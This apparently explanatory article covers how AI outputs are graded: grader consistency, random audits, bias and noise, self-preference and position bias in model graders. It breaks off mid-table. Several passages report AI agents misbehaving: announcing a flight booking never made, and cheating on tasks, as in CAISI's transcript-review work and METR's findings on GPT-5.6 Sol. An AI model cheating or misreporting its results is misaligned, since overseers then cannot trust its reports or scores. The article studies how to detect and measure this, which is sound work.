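# Consistency and random audits in the grading of AI outputs

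## What grading an AI output involves

An AI model's output is whatever it produces for a given prompt or task, such as a paragraph, a number, a piece of code, or a record of actions on a computer. Grading an output means assigning it a verdict or a score. Developers and researchers grade outputs on a very large scale, because most published claims about how capable or safe a model is depend on these grades, as does part of model training. Graders make mistakes, whether they are people, programs or other AI models. Anyone who relies on their grades can look for mistakes by checking whether the grading is consistent and by running an audit, in which more careful graders regrade a random sample of the outputs.

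### From prompt to grade

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent (an AI model that can use software tools) asked to book a flight. Someone writes the prompt and decides what will count as success. The agent looks up flights, calls a booking tool and closes with a message that announces the booking. Its messages and tool calls make up the transcript, and the final state of the airline's database is the outcome. The two may not match, since an agent can announce a booking it never made. The developer therefore has to choose what the grader checks, because a grader that sees only the closing message will pass the agent even when no reservation exists.

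Several graders can assess this output. A short program can check the database for the reservation. A model grader, an AI model instructed to grade, can compare the transcript with a rubric, the written criteria for a good result. A person can read the whole exchange. The developer then needs a rule for combining their grades, such as requiring every grader to pass the output or requiring a weighted total to reach a threshold.

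Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, so developers usually run a task several times. Each attempt produces a new output, which gets its own grade. This variation in the agent is easy to confuse with variation in the grader, which shows up only when somebody grades the same output again.

### Kinds of grader and forms of grade

Programs are the cheapest graders and the easiest to rerun. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses three kinds: one requires the answer to match a reference string exactly, one checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, and one runs generated code against test cases and requires it to pass them all. For question sets such as TriviaQA and MedQA, the study uses a model grader, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which receives the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, and replies YES or NO.

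Model graders, often called large language model (LLM) judges in the literature, can grade free text, where a correct answer may take many forms. According to Anthropic, they cost more than code, may give the same output different grades, and have to be checked by developers against human graders. Expert human grading is the usual standard for that check, but it is slow and expensive, so people tend to grade a sample and leave the rest to a model.

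How well a model grader performs depends on the material. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) collected human grades on two to six outputs per prompt, for 500 general prompts and 500 expert prompts, and compared several model graders with them. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect grading scores 1, the graders averaged 0.811 on the general set and 0.768 on the expert set, for which qualified human checkers are hardest to find.

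Grades come in three forms. Pass or fail is the simplest, and a rubric can break one output into many criteria, each graded yes or no. A score on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, carries more information but is harder to interpret. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, explains that the steps on a scale are ordered but need not be equal in size, and that one grader may give 4s and 5s where another gives 2s and 3s, even if both rank the outputs identically. A preference between two outputs avoids these problems because the grader only has to pick the better one. However, some graders tend to favour the output in a particular position, whatever its content. A preference also doesn't show whether either output is good.

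### What the grades are for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and its score is often just the share of outputs that pass. Safety findings are often produced similarly, except that a grader counts harmful or deceptive outputs instead of correct ones. Anthropic mentions agents that stress-test its models through long adversarial conversations. A finding from such a test depends on how the grader judges the conversation.

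Grades also serve as training rewards. In the usual arrangement, described in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), a model grader decides which of two responses is better, and the decision becomes a signal for adjusting the model under training. A grading error then affects the model as well as the reported results, because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader accepts. The risk grows when the same grader also evaluates the trained model. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, the same graders compute the rewards during training and judge correctness afterwards, so a type of wrong answer they failed to catch could be rewarded in training and then counted as correct in the evaluation. As a safeguard, two more model graders, from different model families, regraded part of the results.

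### Self-consistency, agreement and correctness

Self-consistency is how often one grader gives the same output the same grade when grading it again. Agreement is how often different graders give the same output the same grade. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance. A grade is correct if it matches the reference grade, which is the grade treated as right when grades are checked. The reference grade usually comes from experts after they have settled any disagreements.

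A grader can be perfectly self-consistent and wrong. CORE-Bench is a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce the computational results of published papers. An Anthropic researcher found that its grading program rejected the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". That program will reject the answer on every run. (Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after the team fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, so rigid matching explains only part of the rise.)

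Model graders show the same pattern. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on choosing between two responses. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the best repeatability in the study, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the worst position bias, 0.192 on a scale from 0 (neither position has an advantage) to 0.5 (one position always wins). It chose correctly 64.5% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, where chance is about 50%. Even a repeatable grader therefore needs a separate check against reference grades. *Rubricon* (2026) checked its model grader, GPT-5 mini, in both ways. The grader's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, and a separate test compared its verdicts with those of human experts on more than 3,400 pairs of a response and a criterion.

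Two graders can also agree and both be wrong, and a pair that agrees more often can share more errors. Suppose two graders each give the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10% of outputs. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of outputs and are both wrong on about 1%. If they err on exactly the same outputs, they agree on 100% and are both wrong on 10%.

Real model graders share some of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the right response in 91–93% of comparisons, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine model graders 1,000 items that asked, roughly, whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their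 errors were unrelated. The items were not AI outputs. The reference was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagree, so "wrong" is less clear-cut than on a mathematics test, but the excess is still far too large to be coincidence.

Graders can each score consistently and still disagree with one another. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the spread of scores between three model graders was two to four times the spread from rerunning a single grader. Mistral-Large-3 gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898, and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. Rerunning either grader would not close that gap, and the gap alone does not show which grader is more accurate.

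Grading for correctness depends on a reference, which can itself be wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that human graders agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes, and then takes the human grade as the truth. Written success criteria can also miss a good answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

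### Bias and noise

Bias is error that leans the same way across gradings and does not average out. Noise is unwanted scatter in grades that should be the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, how the two add up. With noise measured by its variance, the relation is

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

where the error is the grade minus the reference grade, and bias is the average error. Take an output that deserves a 6 and receives a 7, an 8 and a 9. The errors are 1, 2 and 3, so the bias is 2 and the noise variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.67, which equals 4 + 0.67. Averaging the three grades gives an 8. That removes the scatter and leaves the output two points too high.

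Noise can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had model graders score responses to 29 questions over 50 trials, and attributed 44.7% of the variance in the scores to regrading the same responses. More gradings would reduce the uncertainty from this noise, but not a grader's bias.

*CyclicJudge* (2026) expresses the difference in a formula for the uncertainty of an average score. The parts that come from random scatter shrink as testers add scenarios or outputs. The part that comes from the graders' different leanings does not. If K graders take part out of a pool of N, it equals

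(variance of the leanings ÷ K) × (N − K)/(N − 1)

which reaches zero only when the whole pool takes part. Even then the formula measures each grader against the average of the pool, so a lean that all of them share never enters it.

Whether a grader's tendency to be strict or lenient counts as bias or noise depends partly on how the work is organised. If one strict person grades everything, their strictness biases the result. If a hundred graders, some strict and some lenient, each grade a random share of the outputs, most of their leanings cancel in the average, but each output's grade still depends on who happened to receive it. Kahneman was mainly interested in this variation between people doing interchangeable jobs.

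### An audit in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,200 questions and a model grader passes or fails each answer. An auditor draws 200 of the answers at random and gives them to human experts, who grade them without seeing the model grader's verdicts. The grades the experts settle on serve as the reference.

| Model grader's verdict | Audited: deserves a pass | Audited: deserves a fail | All audited | Not audited |
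|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pass | 108 | 24 | 132 | 660 |
| Fail | 12 | 56 | 68 | 340 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 | 1,000 |

The 24 answers that passed without deserving it are false passes, and the 12 that failed without deserving it are false fails. Three rates follow:

- Sensitivity, the share of deserving answers that the grader passes, is 108/120 = 0.90.
- Specificity, the share of undeserving answers that it fails, is 56/80 = 0.70.
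- The error rate is (24 + 12)/200 = 18%.

Because the sample is random, these rates also estimate the rates among the 1,000 unaudited answers, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size.

Sensitivity and specificity have to be considered together. As Lee and colleagues point out, a grader that passes every answer has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and reports a perfect score regardless of the answers' quality. On these 200 answers, it would be wrong 40% of the time, but its grades would be perfectly consistent, and a second grader of the same kind would give all the same grades.

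The equation for bias and noise applies here too. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, a false pass is an error of +1 and a false fail is an error of −1. The bias is (24 − 12)/200 = 0.06, the difference between the 66% of audited answers that the grader passes and the 60% that deserve to pass. The mean squared error is 36/200 = 0.18, the same as the error rate. Subtracting the squared bias, 0.0036, leaves a noise variance of 0.1764.

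Nearly all of the squared error is therefore scatter, but the bias makes the reported pass rate six points too high. All 36 errors matter to someone who uses each grade separately, as in training. This calculation measures scatter across different answers, so checking whether the model grader repeats those 36 errors would require running it again on the same answers.

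## Should identical outputs receive identical grades?

Running a grader again on the same answers is a useful check only if the same answer ought to get the same grade both times. There is a short argument that it should:

1. A grade states how well an output meets a rubric.
2. The same output, under the same rubric, meets it equally well every time.
3. So if an output receives two different grades, at least one of them is wrong.

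If identical outputs should receive identical grades, anyone can find evidence of grading errors without knowing the right grades. Suppose the model grader in the audit example regrades the 200 audited answers and changes its verdict on 20 of them. Each of those 20 answers has one pass and one fail, and one of the two must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 400 verdicts, or 5%, are errors. If a share d of the outputs changes verdict between two rounds, the error rate over both rounds is at least d/2. The true rate can be much higher, since a grader that repeats all its errors has d = 0.

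### Where the argument can fail

The conclusion follows only if the rubric, correctly read, allows just one grade, and the first two steps don't state this assumption. A rubric for helpfulness may leave an answer on the border between a 3 and a 4, where careful experts could defend either grade. Both grades are then correct, so the difference between them isn't evidence of error.

Identical grades are still desirable in such a case when the grades are used to compare models. Suppose two companies' models give the same answer word for word, and one gets a 3 and the other a 4. The rubric allows both grades, but the benchmark now shows a difference between the models that this answer does not support. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether one answer is good enough.

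Grading on a curve complicates the first step, because a curved grade states how an output compares with other outputs. The same essay can earn the top grade in a weak class and a middling one in a strong class. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores and ranks for the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then graded all eight answers to every question, scoring them from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranking them from best to worst. The lowest-placed model, Qwen 3.8 27B, averaged 16.41 points out of 25, but its average rank was 6.99 out of 8. Weaker competitors would have improved its rank, but under the rubric its score should have stayed the same.

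The rankings also allowed no ties. If two of the eight models had submitted the same text, every grader would have had to rank one copy above the other. A forced preference between two outputs has the same defect. A narrower version of the argument still holds. If the format allows ties, the same output should get the same grade under the same rubric and against the same competitors.

A grade may also depend on more than the text. A teacher can fail a perfect essay because the student copied it, which makes it poor evidence of what the student can do. People similarly use benchmark scores to judge a model, and an answer the model memorised during training is weaker evidence of its ability than the same answer worked out afresh.

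An evaluator can either grade the text alone and be careful about what to conclude from the grade, or write a rubric that covers how the model arrived at the text. Under such a rubric, two outputs with the same text may still differ in how the model produced them, so the argument for identical grades may not apply.

### What "identical" can mean

Identical replies to the same prompt should receive the same grade if the rubric covers only the text and allows only one grade for it. An agent's closing message, however, is only part of its output, so two flight-booking agents can end with the same message and deserve different grades.

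The same text often needs a different grade when it answers a different prompt. "Take one tablet twice a day" may be correct for one medicine and dangerous for another, so a grader can err by being too consistent. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. The graders were apparently rewarding length regardless of the question.

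Whether a paraphrase deserves the same grade as the original depends on whether the rubric covers wording. If the only criterion is a correct answer, "a dozen" and "12" should both pass. But IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, contains instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check. A paraphrase that adds a comma fails that instruction even though its meaning is the same.

When the medical study compared answers to the same question from the same grader, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can cover more and completeness was one of the five criteria. The study did not hold content fixed, so it can't show how much padding alone would improve an answer's rank.

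Researchers have measured how much grades change in the two remaining cases, when the same text appears under a different author's name and when different reasoning leads to the same final answer.

### The same text under different names

An author's name can justify a different grade if the rubric makes authorship relevant, for instance by asking whether a letter suits the person who is supposed to sign it. Most rubrics don't, and a grader that responds to the name is making a mistake in those cases.

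In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how much a statement's stated author affects models' ratings of it. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a model from the French company Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it attributed the statement, usually falsely, to one of the four models, an unspecified model, "a person", or a person from China, France or the United States. This produced 192,000 ratings.

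When no author was named, the average rating was above 0.90 for every combination of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the average for all four raters. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 0.06 overall and 0.24 on international politics. It rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0 cited an expectation that a Chinese author would support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal health care fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author became "a person from the USA".

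These models were rating their agreement with opinions, without a detailed rubric. The statements were clear enough without the speaker's background, though such background can sometimes help a reader interpret an opinion. DeepSeek's explanation was about what the author ought to think, which is no reason to agree or disagree with the text. The drops to 0 are hand-picked single ratings, so the averages are a better guide to the size of the effect. The direction also varied by topic, and on the war in Gaza, attributing the text to a Chinese person raised DeepSeek's average by about 0.01.

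Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used newer models and a proper rubric. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then graded the sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. The prompt described each set as "your own selection" in some gradings and as the work of "another language model" in others, regardless of which model had chosen it.

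The description "your own" raised the average grade by 0.43 points, and all ten graders gave higher grades under it. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points) because the researchers had deliberately paired sets that the grader rated about equally without a label. In a follow-up with research proposals, graded from 1 to 10, the same description raised the overall grade by about 0.2 but lowered the feasibility grade by about 0.1.

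In Germani and Spitale's study, by contrast, three of the four models gave lower average ratings to statements that the prompt described as their own. Self-attribution therefore doesn't always raise a model's ratings, and an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. Leaving out the model's name is simpler, but the text may still contain traces of the model that wrote it.

### Graders and their own models' outputs

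Researchers use "self-preference" for a model grader's tendency to favour outputs that the same model produced. It is difficult to measure because a good model may rank its own answers highly for the plain reason that they are good. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the grader. For every answer they calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the answer's own model

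where rank 1 is best. If the other graders place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the result is 2. With the models' names hidden, the average was 1.22 places, and all eight graders favoured their own answers. Taking away the rubric left the figure at 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. Showing the names barely changed it either, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of 200. That is far from the clear effect of labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the name of a model is a less direct cue than the words "your own".

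The study also reports two other measures, and they can give quite different impressions of the same grader:

| Grader | Places its own answer higher than other graders do, by | Scores its own answer higher than other graders do, by (0–5 scale) | Ranks its own answer above a competitor's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places | −0.75 | 93.7% |
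| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places | 0.64 | 30.2% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other graders also ranked its answers best overall. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers above its competitors', but still ranked them higher than any other grader did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores but better ranks than the other graders did, which can happen if it generally scores strictly. The rank comparison is the most informative of the three comparisons because it looks at how different graders rank the same answer and doesn't depend on how generously each one scores.

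This result doesn't show which graders are right, because the physicians' review of the answers was incomplete when the study came out and there were no reference grades. The other seven graders might have underrated an answer that the model that wrote it ranked correctly.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check. They took the cases in which an output objectively failed a criterion, counted how often a model grader passed it anyway, and calculated

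ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own outputs ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Suppose the 200 audited answers came from a model unrelated to the grader. The grader passed 24 of the 80 undeserving answers, or 30%. If the grader's own model produced 200 answers of the same quality, a ratio of 1.5 would mean that the grader passed 45% of the undeserving ones, or 36 of 80. The reported pass rate would be 72% instead of 66%, although 60% of each model's answers deserve to pass.

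On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, most of the 12 graders had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was the highest, at about 20. But GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and a ratio can be large when both rates are small. On IFEval, all but one of the graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote among five graders from different model families reduced self-preference there without eliminating it.

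Something other than favouritism may also cause a high ratio. A model that misunderstands a problem can give a wrong answer and then accept that answer when grading because of the same misunderstanding. It might accept another model's identical mistake just as readily. Pombal and colleagues report that their effect remains after controls for difficulty and grader quality, but similar controls have weakened other results. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how a grader votes when its own answer is involved with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

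*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was legitimate, because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a grader favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly where the model had done badly on the task. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference in that study, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit from more reasoning effort on IFEval.

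Chae and colleagues also ran their story experiment without labels. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's sets highly. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each grader. When they left out two graders that gave almost everything the same scores, they found no self-preference in the average grade (0.003 points). Including those two raised the estimate to 0.18 points, but a more flexible calculation with all ten graders again showed no significant effect.

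The medical answers contained writing by the models, while the story sets did not, since every element came from the same list. Graders may therefore respond to familiar style, formatting or ways of reasoning, which would explain why self-preference appeared in one study and not the other. The two studies also used different models, tasks and statistical methods, so this is an untested guess. For now, evaluators comparing models should avoid relying on a grader that is also one of the models being compared.

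### The same result by different routes

A student can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s, which gives the right answer by an invalid method. If the rubric requires only the right answer, this student should get the same grade as one who divides both numbers by 16. If it requires valid reasoning, they should get different grades. Neither rubric is wrong in itself, but a teacher needs the second to find out whether the student can simplify other fractions.

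How an agent reaches a result can matter more than the result itself. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center uses several model graders to look for known kinds of cheating. The graders read the full record of an agent's run, along with its original score and information about the intended solution, and can add a flag when cheating led directly to a successful result. Two runs with the same original score can then receive different assessments, because the second grading also covers how the agent reached its result.

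How much this can change a published number is clear from an evaluation by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended heavily on how METR graded those attempts:

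| Grade for attempts with detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No grade (attempts dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, even though the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. A grader could apply any of the three rules with perfect consistency.

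Each rule has some merit. Counting the attempts as failures fits the usual meaning of a completed task, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Dropping them avoids assuming that it couldn't, but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing result by any means, but few people who read about a time horizon would take it to mean that.

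METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure is still the best default for a claim about solving tasks, because it gives no credit for breaking the task's conditions. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so those conditions need to be clear to both the model and the grader.

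### "Treat like cases alike"

The demand for identical grades is a version of the maxim "treat like cases alike", which has shaped thinking about equality and legal precedent since Aristotle. In 1982 the legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* that the maxim has no content of its own. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so people who want to apply the maxim first need a standard, from outside it, for which likenesses count. Once they have that standard, Westen argued, they can apply it directly to each case and no longer need the maxim.

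The objection applies well to grading. Suppose a rubric awards a pass to every answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine. A grader who applies it properly to two identical answers will give them the same grade without ever comparing them. If the grader fails one correct answer, the error is failing a correct answer, whatever grade the other received. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, quotes Westen's further claim that restating rights in terms of equality "engenders profound conceptual confusion". An emphasis on consistency can cause similar confusion in grading. If each of the 24 false passes in the audit example had an exact duplicate, a perfectly consistent grader would pass the duplicates too, making 48 errors instead of 24.

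Several scholars accepted part of the objection. Cohen, in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, agreed that the principle of equality supplies no standard for deciding whose situations are similar. Others replied that this makes equality insufficient but not meaningless, because the principle still implies that a difference in treatment matters. It also requires a judge who has found two cases alike, given the purpose of the law, to treat them the same way. *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?* challenged the absoluteness of Westen's thesis, which a single counterexample would defeat.

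An answer on the border between a 3 and a 4 looks like such a counterexample. The rubric permits either grade, so an evaluator who applied it directly to each answer could give one company's model a 3 and another's a 4 for identical text. The demand for equal treatment rules this out. Westen could reply that the demand is just another outside standard, a rule that competing models must face the same scale, and that the evaluator should write it down with the others. But that rule itself requires treating two outputs alike, so the grading still seems to depend partly on equality.

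Westen's point about where likeness comes from is harder to answer. METR could not have worked out from the idea of consistency alone whether a success gained by cheating is like an honest success or like a failure. The rubric has to specify that, as well as whether the author, the wording and the competing outputs matter.

It also has to specify which differences to ignore. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that treating unlike cases alike can be deliberate in legal precedent. Pass-or-fail grading does the same thing routinely, since the 108 audited answers that rightly passed were surely not equally good.

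Once the rubric is this explicit, an evaluator can test a grader against it by changing one thing at a time. If the rubric excludes authorship, changing the author's name should not change the grade. UZH News' *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the University of Zurich's account of Germani and Spitale's study, recommends running the same evaluation with and without the source. If the rubric asks whether the text answers the question, replacing the question with an unrelated one should lower the grade. This second test would detect a grader that gives every text a 4, which the first test would miss.

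## Does the same grader give the same grade twice?

A program that checks for an exact match gives the same output the same grade every time, but model graders and people often don't. Their inconsistency has several unrelated causes, so fixing one may do nothing about the others.

### Why a model grader can change its grade

A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random. If "pass" has a probability of 0.7 and "fail" has 0.3, the same answer will pass about seven times in ten. Many graders write out their reasoning before the verdict, so a different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different grade. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always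 takes the most likely one.

Even at temperature 0, the verdict isn't fully repeatable. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can affect that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

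*MÖVE* reports that GPT-4o Mini's scores varied across ten runs on 200 items per task, even at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). The effect on averages was small. The 95% confidence interval for the mean score was between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. That is enough to make the order of models with close scores uncertain, but not to confuse a good model with a poor one.

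When a grader compares two responses, their order can also affect the verdict. If an evaluator shuffles the order between runs, a grader biased towards the first response will change some of its verdicts, even if it always gives the same output for the same input.

The wording of the prompt can also change the grade. *The Coin Flip Judge* tried two grading prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, running each of two OpenAI models 20 times per prompt on each question. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in a quarter of the cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the majority verdict from 20 runs is unstable when a grader is close to evenly split. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had model graders score student essays with an original and a reworded rubric, and checked whether the graders stayed in the same order from harshest to most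 lenient. The order was nearly the same for Portuguese essays, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, but the correlation for English essays was only 0.56.

Finally, the grader itself may have changed. Most evaluators reach model graders over the internet, and a provider can replace the model behind a name without announcing it. For this reason, Norman and colleagues warn that their results are a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. Outsiders can't easily measure the effect of an unannounced update, but announced upgrades give some idea of how large the effect could be. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every change of version altered how harshly the grader scored, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that upgraded its grader between two exam years could mistake a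 shift of that size for a change in its students' writing.

### How often model graders repeat a grade

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three openly available models three times each on the same material, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, a benchmark of news summaries, the models labeled each summary as factually consistent with its article or not. On MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie.

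The study measured self-consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. An alpha of 1 means that the runs always match, and 0 means that they match no more often than chance would produce. Researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. The last three columns below give each grader's balanced accuracy on SummaC, the average of its sensitivity and specificity when checked against human labels. (The grader in the audit example would score 80%, the average of 0.90 and 0.70.)

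| Grader | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No grader reached an alpha of 0.8 on either benchmark. If a grader used each of SummaC's two labels half the time, an alpha of 0.79 would mean that two runs matched on about 89% of summaries, and an alpha of 0.33 would mean about 66%. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Putting worked examples in the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not make the graders more self-consistent on SummaC.

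In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, switching off sampling to make graders repeatable did not improve their accuracy, whereas a majority vote raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They conclude that switching off sampling makes graders less accurate, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points could easily be chance, because the accuracy of single runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 2.1 points.

A grader's self-consistency also depends on the criterion it is grading. On a third benchmark, SummEval, graders scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek and Qwen models repeated their scores well for coherence and factual consistency but very poorly for fluency. A single self-consistency figure for a grader can therefore hide large differences between criteria.

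Other studies report much steadier graders. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs at temperature 0, and raising the temperature to 0.3 made little difference. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, running on a local computer, each score 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave 97.3% of the responses the same score all three times, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%.

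Tiwari also had nine people score every response, and the graders' scores, though consistent, agreed only weakly with theirs. Llama's scores correlated at 0.275 with the average human score, and Qwen's at 0.340. Llama was more repeatable than Qwen but less accurate, scoring responses 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 for Qwen. Tiwari doesn't report the graders' temperature, so the high repeatability may come partly from a low setting. All the responses came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, and graders might do better or worse on the output of current models.

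In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), one model grader scored 312 outputs three times and gave the same score each time for only 68.6% of them. The outputs were eight successive attempts at converting each of 39 tables. Most of the changes in score were small, but the system used the scores to pick the best attempt, and the attempts were often close in quality. The attempts with the top score were the same in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables. Changes that would hardly affect an average score can therefore change which attempt the system picks.

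These studies used different tasks, scales and temperatures, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. The percentages also show that there is no general figure for how repeatable model graders are, so an evaluator has to measure repeatability on the material being graded.

An average can also mislead within one study. *The Coin Flip Judge* also ran 50 comparisons on each of its 29 questions, using pairs of responses chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.6% of a grader's verdicts went against its own majority. But the median across questions was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, and each gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on at least eight questions. The instability was concentrated in eight questions per grader, where more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. The study shuffled the order of the responses between trials, so these figures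 combine the effects of sampling and order.

### Repetition and answer order

Norman and colleagues measured position bias and consistency separately. They audited all 21 model graders for position bias and tested 16 for consistency, according to the main text, although the detailed results list 17. Every grader ran at temperature 0, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept short where the provider allowed it. For the consistency test, each grader judged every pair of responses three to five times in both orders. The researchers disabled caching so that repeated requests would not return a stored copy of the earlier verdict.

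In the results below, test-retest reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict. Position bias again ranges from 0 to 0.5.

| Grader | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
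| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
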